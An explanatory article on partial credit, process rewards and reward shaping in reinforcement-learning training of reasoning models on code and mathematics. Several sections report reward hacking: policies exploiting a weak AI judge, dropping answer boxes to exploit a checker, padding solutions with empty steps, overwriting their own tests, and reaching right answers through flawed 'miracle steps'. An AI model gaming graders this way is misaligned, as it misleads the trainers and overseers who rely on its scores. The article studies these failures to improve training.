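# Partial credit and step-by-step rewards in training AI on code and mathematics: what they add and how they are gamed

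## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before giving an answer. Developers first train a network to predict text, then usually have it imitate worked examples, and finally apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Code and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can do much of the grading, such as checking whether a program passes all its tests or whether a numerical answer matches the reference.

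The simplest grader rewards only complete success. On hard problems, complete success can be so rare that the model has almost nothing to learn from, so trainers also reward intermediate achievements, such as passing some of the tests, taking a sound step, or earning a few points on a marking scheme. These partial rewards let the model learn where it would otherwise stall, but they also let it earn reward without solving the problem.

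### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for producing answers. A rollout is one complete answer that the policy samples for a problem. A binary reward is 1 if the final result is fully correct and 0 otherwise.

In each step, the trainer takes a batch of problems, samples several rollouts for each, scores them and adjusts the network's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Fixed rules checked the mathematical answers and test cases checked the programs. The model also received a reward for putting its working inside the right tags. During training, its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company skipped the imitation stage, so the improvement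 came from rewards alone.

A raw score is a poor guide to what the policy should do more of, because on an easy problem every rollout earns a 1. What matters is the advantage, meaning how much better a rollout did than some baseline. Its sign decides whether the rollout becomes more or less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the policy. DeepSeek's researchers removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used the average score of the other attempts at the same question instead. They named the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

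A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A common alternative, leave-one-out or RLOO, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, sets A_i to r_i minus the average reward of the other rollouts and skips the division.

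The update then multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) by the advantage of the rollout that contains it, so every token in a rollout gets the same multiplier. A solution that sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in its last line therefore loses probability on its good steps as well as the bad one, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* Plain GRPO does little credit assignment, which means dividing credit or blame for a result among the steps that led to it.

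### When every rollout fails

Suppose one of the four rollouts in a group is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The update makes the correct rollout more likely and the failures less likely. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

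| Rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.67, −0.67, 0.67, −0.67 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A rare success changes the policy more than a common one, as a trainer would want, but the policy has to produce that success first. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both a success and a failure, and so gives a signal, with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G (*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For small p, this is about Gp. At p = 1%, 4% of groups of four give a signal, as do about 15% of groups of sixteen. At p = 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups of sixteen do.

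Groups in which every rollout succeeds are as uninformative as groups in which every rollout fails, though the policy has less left to learn from them. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, recorded both cases while training a nine-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With four rollouts per group, 69% of groups were uninformative. They also proved that estimating this share from the average success rate always gives too low a figure, because problems differ in difficulty. For example, if the policy solves half its problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average success rate of 50% would suggest that one in eight groups of four is uninformative, when 96% are.

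Some remedies do not change the reward. The recipe in *DAPO* (2025) samples more problems than it needs and drops those whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, so that every batch is full of usable groups. Singh and colleagues predicted success rates before sampling and trained mostly on problems near 50%, which gained 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another for the same number of generated tokens. Both methods save computation, but they do so by steering training towards problems the policy can already sometimes solve. Nie and colleagues instead used a fixed baseline, with A = 2r − 1, so that each rollout in a failed group gets −1. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 73.8%, against 28.4% for a group-average method. The gap is large, but it comes from easy problems and very small groups. The fixed baseline also penalises every failure equally, including one that was a single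 line from being right.

Rewards can also stay at zero because the code that extracts the answer is faulty. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, advises readers with this problem to check that code as well as the spread of rewards in each group.

### Four ways to pay for part of a solution

An intermediate reward gives some failed attempts more credit than others. Researchers call a reward sparse if it comes rarely or only at the end, and dense if it comes at many steps or has many possible values.

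For code, the obvious choice is the pass-rate reward:

r = (tests passed) / (tests)

If four programs pass 8, 5, 5 and 2 of a problem's ten tests, the binary reward gives all four zero because none passes every test. The pass-rate reward gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These advantages give the policy a direction to move in, though it may not be the right one. GRPO can also turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program passes a single test and the other three pass none, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as when one program passes all ten tests and the other three pass none. RLOO would give the program that passes a single test an advantage of only 0.1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement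 Learning for Code Generation*, suggest this amplification as a reason why partial credit sped up early learning more under GRPO than under RLOO.

Mathematical working has no unit tests, but its steps can be rewarded individually. These process rewards usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a neural network that developers train on labelled steps to score new ones. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), the score of a step depends on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. A PRM might give a four-step solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which locates the mistake at step three. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that normalizes such scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards, so training can make some parts of a rollout more likely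 and others less likely. A year later, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks for R1-Zero, citing reward hacking in large-scale training and the resources needed to retrain the reward models. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 similarly used only prompts whose answers a program can check, so that noise from a learned grader could not overwhelm the reward signal.

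The rubric reward suits written answers that no program can check. Someone lists criteria for a good answer and gives each a weight. An AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry. For example, if a proof by induction can earn 1 point for the base case, 2 for stating the hypothesis correctly and 4 for the inductive step, a proof that manages only the first two gets 3/7, or about 0.43. Rubrics can also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which a fault has a negative weight, and an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight.

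Finally, a policy can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer checks every inference. The intermediate reward is based on how many steps the checker accepts. If a proof breaks a theorem into five lemmas and the checker accepts the proofs of three, the reward might be 0.6. It is far harder to get an invalid step past this grader, but the reward does not account for whether those three lemmas were the easy ones.

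### Reward hacking, and where the loopholes lie

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The idea is older than reasoning models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and so makes messes to clean.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward, which training maximizes, with the true reward. The pair is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot has three equally valuable rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although its true reward is lower. A proxy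 that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

Pass rate fails this test because a policy can raise it while fully solving fewer problems. Suppose one policy fully solves a problem half the time and otherwise fails every test, while another always passes exactly eight of ten tests. The first averages 0.5 on both pass rate and binary reward, while the second averages 0.8 on pass rate and 0 on binary reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may act at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, falls under the first exception. The theorem shows that some change in policy would raise one reward and lower the other, but not that training will find it, so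 for any particular reward one has to look at where the loophole is and how easily a policy gets there.

The first of three places to look for gaming is the grader, which may credit something that did not happen. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak AI judge, then had three stronger models re-grade the criteria newly marked as satisfied at each checkpoint. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Because the stronger judges are also AI models, these figures measure their disagreement with the training judge, not its actual error rate, but the rise under the weak judge is hard to explain unless the model was learning to exploit it. Mechanical checkers have milder forms of the same weakness. One of Singh and colleagues' answer checkers used the last number in a solution when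 there was no answer in the requested box, and the models gradually stopped boxing their answers during training. A program that overwrites its own tests also belongs here because the recorded verdict is false, although *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) classes this as reward tampering, which it distinguishes from gaming a reward that works as written.

A policy can also exploit how scores are combined, even when the grader scores each part correctly. If a trainer adds up step scores, three good steps at 0.9 each earn 2.7, and the same solution padded to six correct but trivial steps earns 5.4. Weighted sums of sub-goals have a related problem. In chess, a trainer might give a small reward for a legal move and a larger one for a strong move. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) warns that a policy can raise such a total by perfecting the easy part while the hard part stops improving.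 Under GRPO, giving the easy part a small weight protects less than it seems to, because in a group where no rollout earns the main reward, all the differences come from the minor one, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes groups of eight rollouts exactly and finds no single conservative weight that is safe across the conditions it covers.

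Even when every verdict is correct and summing them does no harm, the score may still not measure progress. Li and colleagues give an example from their own training data, in which the task was to replace each entry of a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One rollout multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each entry in turn, and it passed 84% of the tests before the very large numbers made it run out of time. Another took a more promising approach but made a logical error and passed fewer. The first program gets the higher score, although the second is closer to a solution that passes every test. Stricter tests of the same kind would not necessarily change that ranking, just as a better judge does not make up for a rubric that leaves out what matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues used their stronger judge, graders who had the rubric preferred the trained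 model's answers, but graders without it preferred the answers from before training.

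## When an added reward changes which behaviour is best

Researchers ran into this problem decades before they began training language models on unit tests. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learner to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner towards behaviour it would take too long to find by itself. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not punish riding away from it. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theory of shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

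A made-up example shows how circling can earn more than reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, reaching it earns 100 and ends the ride, each step closer earns 1, and steps away carry no penalty. Riding straight there earns 110. A circle with five steps towards the goal and five away from it earns 5 per lap, so 23 laps earn 115, and without a time limit the total is unlimited. The learner can also collect the first 5 long before it first reaches the goal. Penalising every step does not necessarily help. In Klassen's version, every step loses 1 and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3, so one step forward and one step back still give a net gain of 1.

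### A bonus that cancels out

The obvious repair is to charge as much for retreating as approaching pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general theorem. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from a state s to a next state s', and a reward for each move. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward i moves ahead multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The trainer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds to each move the bonus

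F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best with this bonus exactly when it is best without it. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a worse policy score highest, unless the trainer knows something more about the environment.

The proof for episodes that end is short. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

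[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope. For an episode of N moves, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives,

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all policies. Because the policy affects where and when the episode ends, the trainer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. The shaped return is then the original return minus a constant, so the ranking of policies does not change.

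Suppose the cyclist's potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, with γ = 1. Each step closer adds 1 to the reward, each step away subtracts 1, and a full circle adds nothing. The direct ride collects a total bonus of 10. A ride that is still circling when time runs out also collects 10, because its final state also has potential zero and the last move adds whatever distance was left. The two rides' total rewards therefore differ only by the 100 for reaching the goal.

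Grześ shows that an added reward based on potentials can change which behaviour is best when final states have nonzero potentials. Suppose an agent can choose between an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of zero and with γ = 1, the agent earns 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second. The second ending earns more for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when the trainer cuts it off at a time limit, solves the problem. Withholding the added reward on the last move does not, because the potentials of the states just before the two endings can differ in the same way.

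The potential does not have to be accurate, because a bad one may slow learning but cannot change how behaviours rank. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain why. It proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates of each action's worth include Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects. Klassen notes that the ideal guess is the return the best policy would get from each state.

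Potentials can also reward subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, described by Klassen, an agent on a grid has to visit four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps for a direct trip to the goal, so each new flag raises the potential by t/5. The agent gets partial credit for each flag, but the credit cancels out over the whole episode.

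Recent papers differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout, relying on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a predictor of output length as a potential for language models, and recommends keeping it fixed because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. The telescoping sum suggests a way to reconcile them. The terms cancel as long as the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on arriving there. If the trainer updates the potential in between and subtracts the new value, the difference stays in the return.

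### Text does not go in circles

For a language model, a state is the problem plus the text written so far, and an action adds a token or a step. Because the text only gets longer, the model can't collect rewards by returning to an earlier state, but it can add another step that earns a score. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added up the scores of a process reward model and saw solutions fill with short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a bonus for every step favours delaying the end of an episode.

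The theorem applies differently to circles and to padding. A cyclist can reach the same spot by many routes, so a reward that depends on the route may not fit any potential. A text has only one history, so a trainer can define Φ as the sum of all the step scores so far, and with γ = 1 any set of step scores then has the form Φ(s') − Φ(s). However, the summed scores violate the condition on the final state. In the earlier example of three steps at 0.9 each, the finished solution has a potential of 2.7, and padding it to six steps raises this to 5.4. If the trainer set the final potential to zero, the last move would subtract the whole amount and padding would earn nothing.

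Padding becomes worthless sooner if the potential is the grader's latest score instead of the running sum. A filler step that leaves the score at 0.9 earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. One of Gao and colleagues' corrections likewise rewards differences between neighbouring scores. Even if the grader wrongly raises its score from 0.5 to 0.9 for a filler step, the model loses the extra 0.4 by the end. By contrast, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model designs dense rewards, are not limited to potentials, so a bad reward from the language model can change which policy is best.

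Under GRPO, a bonus with this protection can have no effect on training. All rollouts for a problem start from the same text, so a correctly built bonus adds the same constant to each rollout's total. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant, so a group of failed rollouts still gives no signal. The bonus can affect training only if the trainer calculates a separate advantage for each step from the rewards that follow it. With γ = 1, the rewards from text s onwards add up to the final reward minus Φ(s). A wrong answer therefore counts more heavily against a step taken from a promising position than against one taken from a hopeless one.

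### Why the pass rate is not shaping

A pass-rate reward is given once, at the end, so a model cannot collect it repeatedly by padding its answer. It still changes the goal because, in terms of potentials, it is a final potential that the trainer never subtracts. For example, a policy that always passes 80% of a problem's tests but never solves it has a higher average pass rate than one that solves it 60% of the time and otherwise passes nothing.

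| Policy | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward | Binary reward plus a potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 80% of the tests | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Solves the problem 60% of the time, otherwise passes nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last column assumes the potential is zero before the model writes anything. The bonus keeps the binary reward's ranking, but the pass rate reverses it.

A policy that always passes every test earns the maximum of 1 under both rewards. Their disagreement about other policies would matter less if training reliably produced such a policy. On hard problems, though, training selects among imperfect policies, and the pass rate favours a risky policy only if it succeeds often. A policy that passes either every test or none has to solve the problem more than 80% of the time to beat one that reliably passes 80% of the tests. If its failed attempts instead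 passed half the tests, it would need to solve the problem more than 60% of the time.

Trainers can also keep the binary reward and add the pass rate with a small weight, which makes a wrong ranking less likely but still possible. With a weight of 0.1, the policy that always passes 80% of the tests earns 0.08, and an all-or-nothing policy that succeeds with probability q earns 1.1q on average. The ranking is wrong only if q is below about 7%, but success rates on hard problems are often lower than that. Rewarding a milestone only once has the same limitation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which behaviour scores higher.

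### How rarely two rewards agree

The pass rate is a typical hackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost every pair of rewards is hackable has a simple proof for policies that can take the whole history into account, as a language model does. The proof mixes a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. In the coding example, the mixture solves the problem with probability λ and otherwise fails every test, so it earns λ on average under either reward. A policy that always passes 80% of the tests is equivalent to the mixture with λ = 0 under the binary reward and to the one with λ = 0.8 under the pass rate. Any mixture in between, such as λ = 0.4, is better than this policy on the binary reward and worse on the pass rate. The argument fails only if every policy has the same equivalent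 λ under both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

No single score per rollout can therefore both distinguish among failures and preserve the binary reward's ranking. If one failure scores higher than another, some mixtures of policies will be ranked in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds when only policies close to the best are considered, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but it may become hackable if the true rewards change. Suppose a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, and cleaning them is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room cleaned is then unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy gives more reward for cleaning the first two rooms, which are truly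 worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the third.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single pair of policies in the wrong order is enough, however small the difference. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, which are often harmless because training on the proxy is unlikely to reach them. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring small differences or weighting pairs by the chance that training encounters them, but leave both to later work. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxies for several environments and found that training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

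The size of the accuracy gap that a reward can reverse is therefore more informative than whether the reward can be hacked at all. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward that gives wrong answers 0 and correct ones between 0.8 and 1, depending on how highly a learned model scores the reasoning. The paper presents a proof that this preserves the set of optimal policies. More exactly, the best policy still always answers correctly, but the reward now ranks some of the policies that do so above others. Below the best policy, a less accurate policy can rank above a more accurate one. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time and averages 0.98 for its correct answers earns 0.882, while one that is right 95% of the time and averages 0.90 earns 0.855. This can happen only if the less accurate policy's success rate is more than 80% of the other's,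 whereas rewarding the pass rate can put a policy that never succeeds above one that succeeds 60% of the time.

In the paper's experiments, this reward raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks more than rewarding correctness alone did, by 2.0 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model and 3.8 for an eight-billion-parameter one. It cannot help when every rollout in a group fails, because every wrong answer still earns 0.

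## What intermediate rewards are meant to fix

Rewarding partial success can rank a worse policy above a better one. Trainers accept that risk because a binary reward gives a policy nothing to learn from until it first succeeds, and it gives a correct answer the same score whether the reasoning was sound or faulty.

### Reaching a first success

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that partial credit can get a policy to start learning. It introduces DELTA, a benchmark of computer-generated programming problems grouped into families. Several families adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each one carries. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language with two main kinds of instruction. One removes the colour at the front of the tape and branches on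 it, and the other adds a colour to the end. Because the researchers invented both the language and the puzzles, the solutions could not have been in any model's training data. In the HAS family, a program has to accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject the rest.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. The team then trained it with GRPO on 742 HAS problems, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems per step, and compared three schedules.

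| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Levels off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Pass rate first, then binary | Full solutions stay below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rise abruptly to nearly 100% |

Rewarding the pass rate helps training get started because it distinguishes among failures, but it also rewards programs that don't lead to a solution. A program that rejects every tape, for example, passes every test whose tape lacks the pattern. Even when the model finds a full solution, near misses can influence the update more. Suppose that in a group of 16, one program passes every test, five pass 90%, five pass 60% and five pass 30%. GRPO gives the solution an advantage of 1.46 and each of the 90% programs 1.07, so the total advantage of those five is more than three times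 the solution's. Under a binary reward, the solution gets 3.87 and every other program gets −0.26.

The binary reward can only do this if the model sometimes produces a correct solution. Each step samples 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would produce about three solutions every four steps, while a rate of zero would produce none, however long the run. The warm-up therefore only has to raise the success rate enough for the binary reward to take over.

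*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a possible reason for the long wait before the jump. In its experiments with small models (up to 85 million parameters) in a synthetic world, whether training took off depended on how many groups had contained a success. The paper suggests that successes on different problems strengthen one shared mechanism, although its researchers did not look inside the models to check. If HAS works the same way, the model was making progress during the 450 flat steps that the success rate did not yet show, and a trainer who gave up and restarted would have lost that progress.

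Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps in other settings, but none of these repeats the three-way comparison. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family, Nemotron, also made the jump on HAS. Qwen made it on a set of simulations of bouncing balls, but it could already solve some of those problems, so the team used the binary reward alone. On REGEX, a Manufactoria family that Qwen could already solve, though rarely, 100 steps of pass-rate reward made later training faster and steadier than starting with the binary reward, but were not necessary. The warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the pass rate rose a little and levelled off while full solutions stayed at zero. Training for 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs, and the published settings list a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much luck affected the timing of the jump.

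Other experiments give conflicting results on how much a dense reward can help a policy whose initial success rate is near zero. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had about a 0.5% chance of producing a target film quotation. A sparse reward failed to improve on this, while a dense one raised the rate to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics task, though, one version of a larger model earned an average dense reward of about 0.6 by the end of training but never matched the full target solution. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that dense rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed on a graph-search task that their base model never solved. The official code for several methods was unavailable, so they had to write their own versions, which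 leaves some doubt about the failures.

Adding easier problems to the training set did work for Prakash and Buvanesh. Sun and colleagues also found that practice on REGEX, which involves matching patterns, led to near-complete mastery of HAS, while practice on a similarly difficult family that involves comparing numbers did not. Easy problems can also crowd out hard ones. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a policy keeps improving on problems it can solve and stops learning on the rest. Partial credit and easier problems thus both seem to help only when what they teach leads toward a full solution, which is difficult to know in advance.

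### When labels for whole solutions are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a result that seems to count against paying for steps. They compared two datasets of the same attempts, one recording a reward for every step and the other only the total. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then gives these estimates to any algorithm that needs rewards for steps. For any policy, the gap between its true average reward and its average under the estimates is, up to a constant, at most

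H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a fixed error, the amount of data needed under this bound grows with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps raises it eightfold. This growth is substantial but polynomial, whereas exponential growth had seemed possible from earlier reasoning.

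Everything then depends on C, the coverage ratio:

C = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of
(how often the policy being judged reaches s and takes a) / (how often the policy that collected the data does)

In a maze, many routes pass through the same junction, so the data can cover every junction without covering every route. Text has no such junctions, because each state contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues note that for token-by-token generation, covering the states essentially means covering whole solutions. If the policy that collected the data solves a problem with probability p, and the policy being judged always solves it, C is at least 1/p. C is at least 100 at a success rate of 1%, and at least a million at one in a million. If no attempt can succeed, C is infinite, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. A binary reward also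 gives GRPO no signal in this case.

Step labels on the same failed attempts would not solve the problem, because in the worst case any method needs a number of attempts at least proportional to C, whichever kind of label it uses. In DELTA, partial credit changed the data. Each update moved the policy, so the next batch of programs came from somewhere closer to a solution. Jia and colleagues prove their guarantee only for data collected in advance and leave learning from fresh attempts to later work. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies that case and proves that feedback on outcomes can be exponentially less efficient than feedback on steps. Together, the theorems support the case for intermediate rewards when a policy still has to find its first solutions, and weaken it when good solutions are already common.

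Jia and colleagues also asked how to turn final results into step rewards. One option is to reward each step with the chance of success after it, estimated by having some policy finish the solution many times. They constructed a case in which the policy that maximizes this reward performs at least a third short of the best possible. The other option is to reward the change in that chance, called the step's advantage, and they proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. For text, rewarding the advantage amounts to adding a potential-based bonus to the binary reward, with the chance of success as the potential.

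### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose two of four rollouts reach the right answer, one by a valid derivation and the other by a lucky guess after a page of errors. Under a binary reward, GRPO gives both an advantage of 1, so training makes the errors more likely as well as the valid derivation.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind measured this effect in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. The other repeatedly sampled its own solutions, kept those with the right final answer and trained on them. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time. Human annotators then checked solutions with right final answers and found at least one mistaken step in 11.4% of those from the imitating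 version and 19.8% from the other. These last two figures are rough. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if only mistakes marked by both annotators counted, and rise to 31.7% if mistakes marked by either one counted.

The study also found that people do not have to label every step. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer, but its predictions agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with the final results it had trained on (77%). They argue that this is because recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When they used such a model to choose solutions for further training, instead of checking final answers directly, the rate of mistaken reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

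They also had a safety argument for step feedback. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by making them easier to please. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) called supervising steps "inherently safer" than supervising results. They argued that it rewards reasoning people endorse, whereas a right result is only a stand-in for good behaviour, and a model could learn to exploit the difference. People can also read and check the reasoning more easily. The OpenAI team reported that supervising steps improved performance too, whereas safety measures often reduce it. Choosing among 100 solutions to each of a set of recent examination questions, a grader trained on steps picked a correct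 one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on results.

However, Lightman and colleagues used both graders only to rank solutions from a fixed model, which could not adapt to them. The safety argument needs a grader that stays reliable while a policy learns to score well on it, and the padded solutions that Gao and colleagues found show how a grader can fail to do so. A learned judgement of steps is also a proxy, so it is open to the same objection as final results.

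### Miracle Steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) revisited the problem with modern reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding only correct final answers, then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems, most from competitions. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of ways a flawed solution can reach the right answer, and four human annotators revised the list and sorted the cases.

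| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, which happens not to matter | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checking n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring the rule general | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing x = 1003 after a confused passage that does not lead to it | 21 |
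| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might take one mark off for a missing precondition, but a Miracle Step leaves out the derivation.

To find out where the answers reached through Miracle Steps came from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63% for those whose solutions had other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized many of these answers from its training text, because the problems were too hard for it to solve easily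 and most had too many possible answers for blind guessing. But they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Also, 64 attempts leave room for informed guesses. When the right answer was 809, the list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which looks at least as much like narrowing down a range as remembering.

Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The researchers gave four leading models of the time 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 solutions with right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, with Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. These are not typical error rates, because the questions were chosen to be tricky, and o4-mini often left out steps that might have been sound.

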